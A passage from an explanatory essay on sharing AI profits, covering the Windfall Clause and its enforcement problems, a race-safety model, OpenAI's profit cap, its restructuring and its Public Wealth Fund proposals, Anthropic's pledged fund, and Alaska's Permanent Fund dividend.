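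A signatory might try to evade the clause by reorganising under a new parent company. *The Windfall Clause* compares this to a "corporate inversion", in which an American company places itself under a foreign parent to reduce its taxes. Moving abroad wouldn't by itself end the contract, but the obligation would be harder to enforce against a new parent that had never signed, since contracts don't normally bind outsiders. The signatory would presumably have to promise in advance not to reorganise unless the new parent accepted the same obligation.

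A company might also pay its profits out to shareholders before the distributor could claim its part. Delaware law requires dividends to come from what is left after the company's liabilities, and these should include a binding debt under the clause. English law may offer less protection. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, warns that a developer might pay dividends to avoid triggering the clause. It recommends that the contract state its purpose, require good faith and expressly prohibit particular manoeuvres, so that a court can recognise when a company is acting against the spirit of the contract.

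A signatory would gain little by selling its AI to a company that hasn't signed, according to O'Keefe and colleagues, because the sale price would count as profit under the clause. Reinvestment seems harder to deal with, because spending on research reduces reported profit. A company that put all its revenue into building better AI could owe nothing while becoming more powerful every year. Basing the payments on the company's market value would help, since share prices reflect the profits investors expect later. O'Keefe and colleagues find this version promising, but it could oblige a company to pay in a year when it made no profit.

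A signatory might also refuse to pay. By the time it owed large sums, it would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might outspend the distributor in court, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts in countries with reliable legal systems, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor part-ownership of the company and access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. These measures would help against a company that still obeys court orders. O'Keefe said in his talk that he didn't expect the project to solve the wider problem of keeping such a company under the law.

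The clause could also deter new investors. If two companies are equally likely to earn a windfall and one has promised to give much of it away, new investors will prefer the other, and the less public-spirited company may win. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the distributor in shares and remain free to sell new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. This would protect new investors, but the more money the company raised this way, the less would be left to give away. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that if the clause can't avoid creating perverse incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

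### Could the clause make the race safer?

The disadvantage would largely disappear if every competitor signed. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that all the companies in a dangerous race could be better off with a clause than without one.

The analysis builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth 1 minus a number called enmity. A company with enmity of 0 would be just as happy for its rival to win, while one with enmity of 1 would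 regard the rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows the leader is ahead by 0.2 and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − 0.2. If it stays behind, it gets 0.5*s*. Overtaking gives the higher payoff when *s* is above 0.4. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.4, its lead divided by enmity, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%.

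If both companies have pledged a share of the prize to good causes, the winner keeps less and the loser gets some satisfaction from the donations, so the gap between winning and losing narrows. How much it narrows depends on "donation enmity", which measures how much the companies dislike the money going to those causes. At 0 they value a donation as much as keeping the money, and at 1 they think it no better than a disaster. If *e* is enmity, *d* is donation enmity and *t* is the pledged share, the companies behave as if enmity had fallen to *e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). With donation enmity of 0.2, the example works out as follows.

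| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The winner is better off giving away about two-thirds of the prize than keeping all of it, because without the pledge there is usually no prize to win. But the pledge has to be large to make much difference to safety. Under the 2020 brackets, a company with profits of 2% of gross world product gives away only about a tenth of them, which improves safety very little in this example.

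Bova and colleagues distinguish between early clauses, which companies sign before they know who is ahead, and late clauses, which they sign once everyone knows. In their standard early case, with two companies and enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire windfall if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. As the number of competitors grows, the race becomes more dangerous and the companies become more willing to sign. With enough competitors, they would sign even if they disliked the donations more than a rival's victory. The leader gains nothing from a late clause if its lead is big enough for it to be completely safe. Otherwise, there is always a pledge that benefits everyone if donation enmity is 0.5 or less.

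Bova and colleagues conclude that an early promise is credible because companies usually still want a clause after learning who is ahead, though the leader may want to weaken it. In the example, the leader would prefer to cut a full pledge to 65%. However, this only shows that companies want to keep the agreement during the race. Once the winner has built its AI and avoided disaster, the pledge has served its purpose, and the winner would be better off keeping the money. Bova and colleagues recognise that companies must trust one another to pay, and they expect the gains from a clause to give companies a strong reason to find credible ways to commit. But that incentive doesn't make the pledge enforceable, so the commitment problem remains.

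Their clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. This prevents a company from benefiting from a safer race without making the commitment itself, but it also lets any one company block the agreement. Companies may also find it awkward to recruit one another. *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises developers not to promote the clause loudly, because doing so could violate competition law. Following this advice also makes it harder for a signatory to win the public goodwill it hoped for.

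The model also assumes one winner, one round of choices, and no renegotiation. A disaster harms every competitor equally, and nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The pledge is a flat share rather than a set of brackets. Bova and colleagues leave the study of races with several winners, clauses that cross borders, and competitors that aren't companies to later work. A state that wants AI for military reasons, for example, might care little about how its rivals spend their profits. The model gives a reason to think that sharing could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

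### Who decides where the money goes

The effect on safety depends partly on who controls the donations. If the winning company's executives can choose the causes, they may value that almost as much as keeping the money, while the losers may value those donations no more than they value the winner's profits. The gap between winning and losing is then as wide as before, and in the model the pledge has no effect on safety.

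*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* considers what might happen if a company's board directed the windfall. Attentive shareholders might start choosing directors for their views on how to spend it, and political parties might even nominate candidates. Shareholders who were no more attentive than usual could probably still stop gross abuses, such as spending everything on yachts for the chief executive. People without shares would have no vote in either case.

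O'Keefe and colleagues want a separate distributor for this reason. They say that everyone should have some voice, and mention popular elections for some or all of the people who run it, a role for international organisations, and a right for individuals to challenge its decisions in court. Their sketches range from a fund run by experts to a trust that benefits every living person. They also want the arrangement to suit the companies, which may include giving them some influence over the spending. The clause doesn't require any of the democratic features. A company and a distributor could sign a valid contract without asking anyone else, and the contract would give voters no power to change the rate or the recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that the clause leaves control of the AI itself in private hands, a question they say they have largely set aside.

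Voters could still tax the same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a private contract cannot override taxation, that taxes are often more legitimate, and that companies may be more likely to comply with them. They prefer the clause in some circumstances for three reasons. A company can sign it without waiting for new laws. It would take effect before the company was rich enough to lobby against a tax. The money could also go to people in every country, whereas a national tax would mostly benefit the country that collected it.

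However, the clause could reduce a government's tax revenue. In the $5 trillion example, the company gives away just under 10% of its profits. If the distributor counted as a charity, the company could deduct the whole gift and pay about $102 billion less in tax, under the 10% deduction limit and 21% tax rate that O'Keefe and colleagues cite. American voters would in effect be paying for a fifth of a donation they didn't control. Congress could prevent this by disallowing the deduction.

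A heavy new tax on top of the clause might also be too much for the company. In a shorter version of their proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could release the company from its obligations if the combined burden passed a reasonable threshold. A parliament that raised its tax far enough could then move money from the distributor to its own treasury. The full report tentatively recommends that a company petition an independent global body, which would decide whether a tax was good enough to replace the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues think a well-designed global tax should qualify and a badly designed national one should not. This arrangement would let an appointed panel judge the merits of a parliament's tax, though not strike it down.

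The clause leaves voters legally free to tax windfall profits, but one of its main attractions for companies is that it might persuade voters not to. If a company announces that it will share its windfall with the world, a politician who proposes to tax the windfall may have to explain why people abroad should get less. Citizens might reasonably decide that the promise is good enough, but they would be influenced by an offer whose terms the company wrote.

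### Has anyone signed?

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. In 2019 O'Keefe said his team had pitched the idea informally in a few places and received generally positive reactions, but had held no formal talks with companies. OpenAI capped its investors' returns the same year, which is a related but different commitment.

Companies still make similar statements. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each promising to benefit humanity, but none of the quoted promises includes an amount of money.

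The recent promise closest to the Windfall Clause came in October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, and at that valuation the stake would be worth nearly $50 billion.

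The clause takes effect only when profits are extreme, but the pledge has no such condition. Until a company's profits reached about 1.3% of GWP, far above what Aramco earned in 2018, a 5% shareholding would represent a larger share of them than the 2020 brackets would take. Beyond that point the clause would take more, because its rate rises and the shareholding doesn't, although Anthropic says the stake could grow with the company. The larger difference is in who controls the money. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a separate distributor, whereas Anthropic's fund is an entity within the company. Pollard and Grantham-Philips found that the AI companies had not yet decided how their plans would work, how open they would be about them, or who would choose the beneficiaries.

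## OpenAI's profit cap, foundation stake and offer of a public fund

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised in 2019 to pass profits above a cap to a nonprofit. In 2025 it replaced that promise by giving the nonprofit a block of shares. In 2026 it proposed a public fund and discussed giving the US government part of the company. These arrangements would pay different people, and the amounts would vary widely.

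### A cap of a hundred times

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. They called it a "capped-profit" company because each investor could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first round of investors and justified it by the risks those investors were taking (OpenAI, 2019).

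According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. Ten such increases would raise a cap of 100 times the investment to 619 times. For someone who invested $10 million in the first round, the payouts would be as follows.

| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor keeps (cap of 100) | Nonprofit receives (cap of 100) | Nonprofit receives (cap of 619) |
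|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $3.8 billion |

TechCrunch used the same $10 million example when OpenAI announced the cap, and reported worries that the company would end up no different from other AI start-ups. Like the 2020 Windfall Clause, a cap that allows a hundredfold return would matter only if the company became extraordinarily valuable.

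OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples, but it negotiated each cap separately. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which became a partner in July 2019, was not among the first investors. The well-known cap of 100 times therefore applied to only some of the money invested, and outsiders couldn't use it to work out how much the nonprofit might receive.

The 2019 terms included some protection against self-dealing. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees, and everyone who held a stake signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first. But OpenAI warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

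### Ordinary shares instead

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI dropped the plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened.

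The structure that took effect on 28 October 2025 kept the nonprofit in charge but abolished the profit cap. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All these shareholders own the same kind of stock.

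The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so OpenAI would have to be worth about $5 trillion in 2040 for the warrant to pay out, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime. PitchBook (2026) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot calculate its value.

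Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argued for the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). OpenAI also said the new structure would help it raise capital and attract staff. Taylor has a point, because under the cap the nonprofit might have waited decades to receive any money. So far, though, it has made little use of its new wealth. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation planned to give away $1 billion, less than 1% of its stake, and that the nonprofit had cut back its activities considerably after 2019.

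A more suspicious reading is that OpenAI removed the cap just as it was about to limit investors' returns. Anyone who bought in when OpenAI was worth $5 billion or less would have made at least a hundredfold return by October 2025, before allowing for dilution (the fall in each holder's percentage when a company issues new shares). Elon Musk, who left the nonprofit's board in 2018, sued over the company's move away from its charitable origins but lost.

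Jennings attached conditions before agreeing not to object. Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) records that California also obtained commitments. The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, and a Foundation committee can stop the release of a model. None of Jennings's conditions limits what investors can earn. She hired a financial adviser to help check that the nonprofit got a fair deal, but her announcement didn't estimate what the nonprofit's rights under the cap had been worth.

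OpenAI has sold more shares since then. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* reports that a round in March 2026 brought commitments of $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion. If that valuation included the new money and the Foundation bought no shares, its 26% stake would have fallen to about 22%. The same article reports that by 2 December 2026 a further round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion OpenAI wanted.

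OpenAI filed draft papers for a public listing in June, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked that decision to safety. The company now aims to list in the first half of 2027. The Financial Times put its operating loss for the third quarter at about $13.5 billion. A promise to share profits would therefore pay nobody now, whereas the Foundation's shares are already worth a great deal.

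### The Public Wealth Fund

The Foundation's directors decide how to spend its money, and no citizen can claim a part of it. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI proposed something closer to a public dividend. Its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* recommends a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings.

In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the magazine editor Nathan Gardels quotes the proposal at length. He reports that the fund could hold diversified long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in the much larger group of firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Such broad holdings would be useful if most of the gains went to the owners of computers and robots, as in the model by Growiec and colleagues, rather than to AI developers.

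OpenAI was much vaguer about where the money would come from. It wrote that policymakers and AI companies "should work together" to decide how to seed the fund, which could mean a tax, a gift or ordinary public spending. The paper sets no target size and no rule for dividing returns between payments and reinvestment. It also leaves open who would manage the fund and vote its shares. The word "citizen" appears to exclude people in other countries, although OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

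Altman had elsewhere suggested a plan that was more specific and less cautious than the April proposal. Companies above a certain size would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to a public fund. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 5% of each company after two years and 22% after ten (1 − 0.975¹⁰). A company could pay the tax even if it had no profits or spare cash.

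Gardels thought the paper was more ambitious than anything politicians had produced, but that suspicion of the company's self-interest was warranted. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) linked the paper's publication to growing competition and the pressures of OpenAI's upcoming listing. Futurism objected that OpenAI wanted to tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts instead of expanding programmes such as unemployment insurance.

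Some evidence supports Futurism's worry. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and within about two months it had settled for $1.25 trillion, about 11% less. But the worry applies less to a fund that holds many kinds of asset than to one that holds shares in a single AI company.

OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to challenge them. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the $1 million in grants that OpenAI awarded to 14 outside projects in August. One will compare forms of shared ownership, including social wealth funds and employee ownership, and the results are due in 2027. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that technology companies should not make these choices alone.

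### Five per cent for the government

While OpenAI was asking for public debate, it was talking privately to the White House. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that the company had offered to donate 1% to 5% of its equity to start a Public Wealth Fund, at no cost to taxpayers. The two sides had reportedly been discussing the plan for more than a year.

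On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, attributed the remark partly to unrest among Trump's supporters, some of whom were attacking AI companies over lost jobs and the concentration of power. The White House had already rebuffed several attempts by Republican lawmakers to restrain the industry. A public stake would have let Trump respond to his supporters without accepting the rules those lawmakers wanted.

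By July the proposal also covered OpenAI's competitors. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested a 5% contribution from each leading AI company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. If every company contributed, OpenAI would not be at a disadvantage with investors, just as a windfall clause is easier to sign when every competitor signs too.

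Anthropic's position on a government stake is unclear. In October it pledged 5% of its shares, but these would go to its own fund, not to the government. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the administration appears to have announced a deal.

Some supporters of public ownership want it for the influence as well as the money. A piece in The Nation (2026) argues that a government with shares can vote, take board seats and steer a company from the inside, which customers cannot do. A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government very little of this influence, because the Foundation appoints every director. The government would need special rights, or a promise from the Foundation, to have any real say over which models the company releases. The stake could still affect how strictly the government regulates OpenAI, since the government would own part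 of a company it regulates.

### What a company worth $10 trillion would share

Suppose OpenAI is eventually worth $10 trillion, eight times its valuation in late 2026. A 5% stake would be worth $500 billion if the company issued no further shares. That is roughly $1,470 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would receive about $59 a year. At the 2026 valuation, the annual payment would be about $7.

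The yield of the old cap is harder to estimate because nobody outside OpenAI knows all the multiples. The estimate here assumes that investors and employees hold claims based on $200 billion of investment and collect everything until they reach their caps, after which the nonprofit receives the rest. At an average multiple of 10, investors and employees get $2 trillion and the nonprofit gets the remaining $8 trillion.

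| Arrangement | Value at $10 trillion | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, average multiple of 10 | $8 trillion | The nonprofit |
| Cap, average multiple of 25 | $5 trillion | The nonprofit |
| Cap, average multiple of 50 | Nothing | None |
| Foundation's shares, at 22% | $2.2 trillion, plus the warrant | The Foundation |
| Government stake of 5% | $0.5 trillion | A US public fund |

On these assumptions, the cap yields more than a 5% stake at any average multiple below 47.5, and more than the Foundation's present shares at any multiple below 39 (ignoring the warrant). But the cap might well have collected nothing from later investors. An investor who bought ordinary shares at the March 2026 valuation would make just under 12 times their money if the company reached $10 trillion. If investors' claims grew only in line with the company's value, a cap of 20 times would not have affected that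 investor. For the cap to collect much once the company was mature, OpenAI would have had to keep lowering the multiples, as it said in 2019 it expected to do.

The cap also works badly for the nonprofit if the company is very successful but not extraordinarily so. With $2 trillion of claims ahead of it, the nonprofit would get nothing from a company worth $1.25 trillion, whereas 22% of the shares would be worth $275 billion. The cap would give the nonprofit more than the shares only if the company were worth more than about $2.6 trillion. In 2025, the nonprofit therefore gained a large and fairly certain sum but gave up much of its claim on the extreme outcomes that were the reason for the cap. The warrant restores part of that claim, but how much is not public.

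A government stake might also come partly at the Foundation's expense. If OpenAI created new shares for the government, every existing holder's percentage would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation's would fall from 22% to 20.9%. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, that difference would move $110 billion from a charity that is supposed to benefit humanity to a fund for Americans.

### Generosity or goodwill?

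Altman has argued that giving the public a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. Critics suspect that OpenAI is trying to buy goodwill or lighter regulation. Critics quoted in a Fortune headline (2026) called the April proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

The timing gives the critics some support. On 3 June 2026, two days before Trump's remarks and five days before the company filed its draft listing papers, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that mentions public wealth funds. It also asked Congress for a federal safety framework for the most advanced models, and said the framework, once in place, should override state laws on the same risks. California and New York have passed such laws, so the company had something to gain from good relations with the federal government.

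However, OpenAI also wanted the framework to require federal evaluations of the most capable models, and it supported enforceable accountability for developers. It may simply have preferred one national regulator to many state ones. If the reports of year-long talks are right, the offer also began well before the political pressure of June 2026.

The gift need not cost shareholders anything. If OpenAI gives away 5% and the gift raises the value of the whole company by 5.3%, the other shareholders' stakes are worth as much as before (0.95 × 1.053 ≈ 1). The gift might add that much value, even to a company worth over a trillion dollars, if it helps OpenAI avoid a harsher tax or conflicting state laws. Altman would also make this offer if he sincerely believed in sharing, so the offer alone is weak evidence of his reasons.

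The change in the form of the offer seems more informative. A yearly tax of 2.5% would collect about as much as the proposed gift in two years and then continue, and companies would have to pay it whether or not they liked the government's policies. A single donation that the company negotiates with the president is much easier to use as a bargaining chip. But a tax needs a majority in Congress, and Altman may have concluded that only a smaller stake was achievable. OpenAI could answer much of the suspicion by supporting a law that fixed its contribution and kept regulators' treatment of the company out of the bargain.

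### Who has to agree when the terms change?

The 2019 cap lasted less than seven years, although its terms made it a fairly strong promise. Investors signed contracts, returns above the cap had a named owner, and a public official could go to court on behalf of the beneficiaries.

The profit cap was vulnerable because the nonprofit, which had the right to profits above it, could give up that right, just as a creditor can agree to cancel or exchange a debt. The nonprofit exchanged its claim for shares with the unanimous approval of its own board, which also controlled the company, and the company wanted to raise money without a cap. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, though OpenAI agreed that one of the seven would leave it within a year. These directors may have judged the exchange on its merits, but nobody with a separate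 interest in the old terms had to consent. This history strengthens the case for the Windfall Clause's separate distributor, provided that the distributor's directors are independent of the company.

OpenAI promised to cap investors' returns in 2019, when the AI industry barely existed, so the promise was likely to need some revision. If investors had refused to provide the money OpenAI later needed because of the cap, the company would have fallen behind and never made the excess profits that the nonprofit was entitled to. Nobody knows whether OpenAI could have raised $122 billion under a cap.

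The attorneys general of Delaware and California influenced which terms survived. OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but the nonprofit kept it because they resisted. They did not insist on a limit to investors' returns, and that limit was dropped. Both are elected, so voters in their states had some indirect influence over the outcome, but the rest of "all of humanity" had none.

Giving the government shares would be harder for OpenAI to reverse than a promise about future profits, because the government would already own the shares. The company could still dilute the stake, and another funding round of the same relative size as the one in March 2026 would reduce 5% to about 4.3%. Unless Congress passed a law defining the fund's purpose, a later administration might also sell the shares and spend the money on something else.

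## Alaska's oil fund and dividend

Alaska guarded against this kind of raid in 1976, when its voters wrote an oil fund into the state constitution. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, making it the longest-running universal dividend funded by a windfall. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and politicians have treated the two very differently.

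### What voters protected in 1976

In the mid-1970s Alaska expected a flood of oil money. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save some of it for later generations and to stop politicians from wasting it. *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), a state Supreme Court ruling written by Justice Daniel Winfree, traces how the plan changed. An early version would have saved 10% of nearly all mineral revenue, including production taxes. The final amendment requires at least 25% of a narrower set of revenues, made up of mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income, to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund.

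The state may invest the fund's principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. The income goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", a phrase that became the subject of a court case forty years later.

Hammond needed an amendment because Alaska's constitution forbids lawmakers from dedicating revenue to a special purpose. The delegates who drafted it in 1955 and 1956 regarded dedicated revenue as "a fiscal evil" and wanted every programme to compete for money each year on its merits.

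Alaska's constitution protects the number of dollars in the fund's principal but not their purchasing power. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026), the fund was worth $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026. About $73.8 billion of this was principal, including gains on investments the fund had not yet sold. The other $18.1 billion was in the Earnings Reserve Account, which a simple majority of the legislature can spend. Protecting the principal from inflation that year would have required a transfer of about $1.5 billion from the reserve, but lawmakers transferred nothing.

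### An equal cheque and its formula

In 1980 the legislature voted to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down because it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Partly because of that ruling, Alaska paid every eligible resident the same $1,000 in 1982, and equal payments are now the dividend's best-known feature.

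The economists Matthew Berman and Random Reamey write in a 2016 study that lawmakers also meant the dividend to build political support for careful management of the fund, since people who expect a cheque each year have a reason to watch over the money behind it. State Representative George Rauscher (2017) circulated the study with his *Hearing Request for House Bills 65 and 66*.

The formula counted only income the fund had received, including profits on investments it had sold. Officials added up five years of this income and took 21% of the total, slightly more than one year's average. Half of that went to dividends. The Alaska Legislature's *SJR 1*, a file on a proposed constitutional amendment, contains the calculation for 2014.

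| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income for 2010–2014 (1,590 + 2,143 + 1,568 + 2,928 + 3,531) | $11,760 million |
| 21% of that total | $2,469.6 million |
| Half, for dividends | $1,234.8 million |
| Add money left over in the dividend account | $10.6 million |
| Subtract running costs and other obligations | $36.0 million |
| Subtract a reserve for late payments | $0.8 million |
| Available for dividends | $1,208.6 million |
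| Divide among about 641,500 people | $1,884 each |

Basing the dividend on five years of income was meant to keep it steady, but this only partly worked. The 2014 dividend was more than twice the $900 paid in 2013, largely because a heavy loss from the financial crisis was no longer included in the five-year total.

### How the dividend became a yearly choice

Until 2016, Alaskans always received what the formula produced. The 2015 dividend was a record $2,072, and in total it cost more than the state's schools, as Governor Bill Walker pointed out in Petersburg Pilot's *This year's $2,072 PFD is highest ever* (2015). The state was running billion-dollar deficits at the time, according to KNOM's *Alaska’s 2015 PFD is $2,072* (2015). The U.S. Energy Information Administration notes that Alaska was also the only state with neither a state income tax nor a state sales tax, so it had few other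 sources of revenue.

In June 2016 Walker used his veto to cut the transfer for dividends from an estimated $1,362 million to $695.65 million. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what they had expected. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote but didn't. According to the Associated Press (2017), Walker told reporters that the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends. Rauscher objected that the money had stayed in the Earnings Reserve, where it did nothing to close the deficit. Both had a point, because money left in the reserve can still pay for later dividends.

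State Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the dividend law to move the money automatically, with no yearly vote for a governor to veto. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. Justice Winfree reasoned that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, not for money coming out. He thought that an exception for money coming out would have changed the state's budget enough to provoke debate in 1976, and he found almost none. Unless voters amend the constitution again, he concluded, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

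The formula remained in law but was no longer binding. In 2018 lawmakers also limited what the state takes from the fund to a percentage of the fund's average value over five years. The legislature now divides that money between dividends and public services.

Figures in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC History and Projections* (2020) show how the old and new rules conflict. For the budget year that began in July 2019, the fund's average value was $55.87 billion and the draw was 5.25% of that, or $2.93 billion. The old formula would have put $1.88 billion of the draw into dividends of nearly $3,000 each and left $1.05 billion for services. Lawmakers instead spent $1.02 billion on dividends of $1,606 each, which left $1.92 billion for services.

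The payments have since depended on each year's politics. Figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The last two totals are estimates based on the approximate number of recipients.

| Year | Payment per person | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $1,329 million |
| 2016 | $1,022 | $652 million |
| 2020 | $992 | $626 million |
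| 2022 | $3,284 | $2,055 million |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $819 million |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $1,063 million |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $600 million |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $720 million |

Some of these payments include help with energy costs, which made up $298.17 of the 2024 payment (Juneau Empire, *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*) and $200 of the 2026 payment (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The dividend itself was $1,000 in both 2025 and 2026. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the programme's history (KTOO, *Hey Alaskans, it’s time to file for your PFD*, 2026). Lawmakers used to set aside a sum and let officials divide it by the number of recipients, but in 2025 they wrote $1,000 into the budget (Juneau Empire, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025).

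Alaska's government has come to depend on the fund. The yearly draw supplies more than 60% of the revenue that lawmakers can spend freely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. The 2025 dividend took only about 16% of that year's $3.8 billion draw.

### Should the constitution guarantee it?

In 2015, before Walker's veto, Wielechowski proposed writing the dividend formula into the constitution and making the transfer automatic, so that later legislatures could pay more than the formula but never less. The proposal didn't reach the voters. In 2021 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a constitutional guarantee of half the yearly draw for dividends, but the legislature didn't adopt it. Half of the $4.0 billion draw for the budget year that began in July 2026 would have paid about $3,300 to each recipient.

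Wielechowski argued that Alaska's resources belong to its people, that many families need the dividend to make ends meet, and that individuals spend money better than the government does. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that using dividends to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. Cutting each dividend by $1,000 works like a regressive tax, because a family of four loses $4,000, which is 10% of an income of $40,000 but only 1% of an income of $400,000.

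The argument assumes, though, that the alternative to a smaller dividend is a fairer tax. If the alternative is fewer teachers or less health care, poorer families may lose more from those cuts than they would gain from a larger cheque.

Opponents can point out that in 2019 a guaranteed formula would have taken another $868 million from public services, unless lawmakers had raised taxes or drawn more from the fund. The delegates' old worry about dedicated revenue also applies, since schools would have to compete for whatever money was left after the guaranteed dividend was paid.

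In 2025 the trustees of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation called instead for merging the Earnings Reserve with the principal and protecting the whole fund in the constitution. This would make it harder to overspend the earnings on cheques or government, but it would not fix the size of the dividend. The trustees have reason to worry about overspending. To sustain a 5% draw, the fund must earn 5% a year on top of inflation, and it failed to do so over the five years to 2023, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. It did much better in the year to June 2026, when it returned 12.42%.

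### Work, poverty and public services

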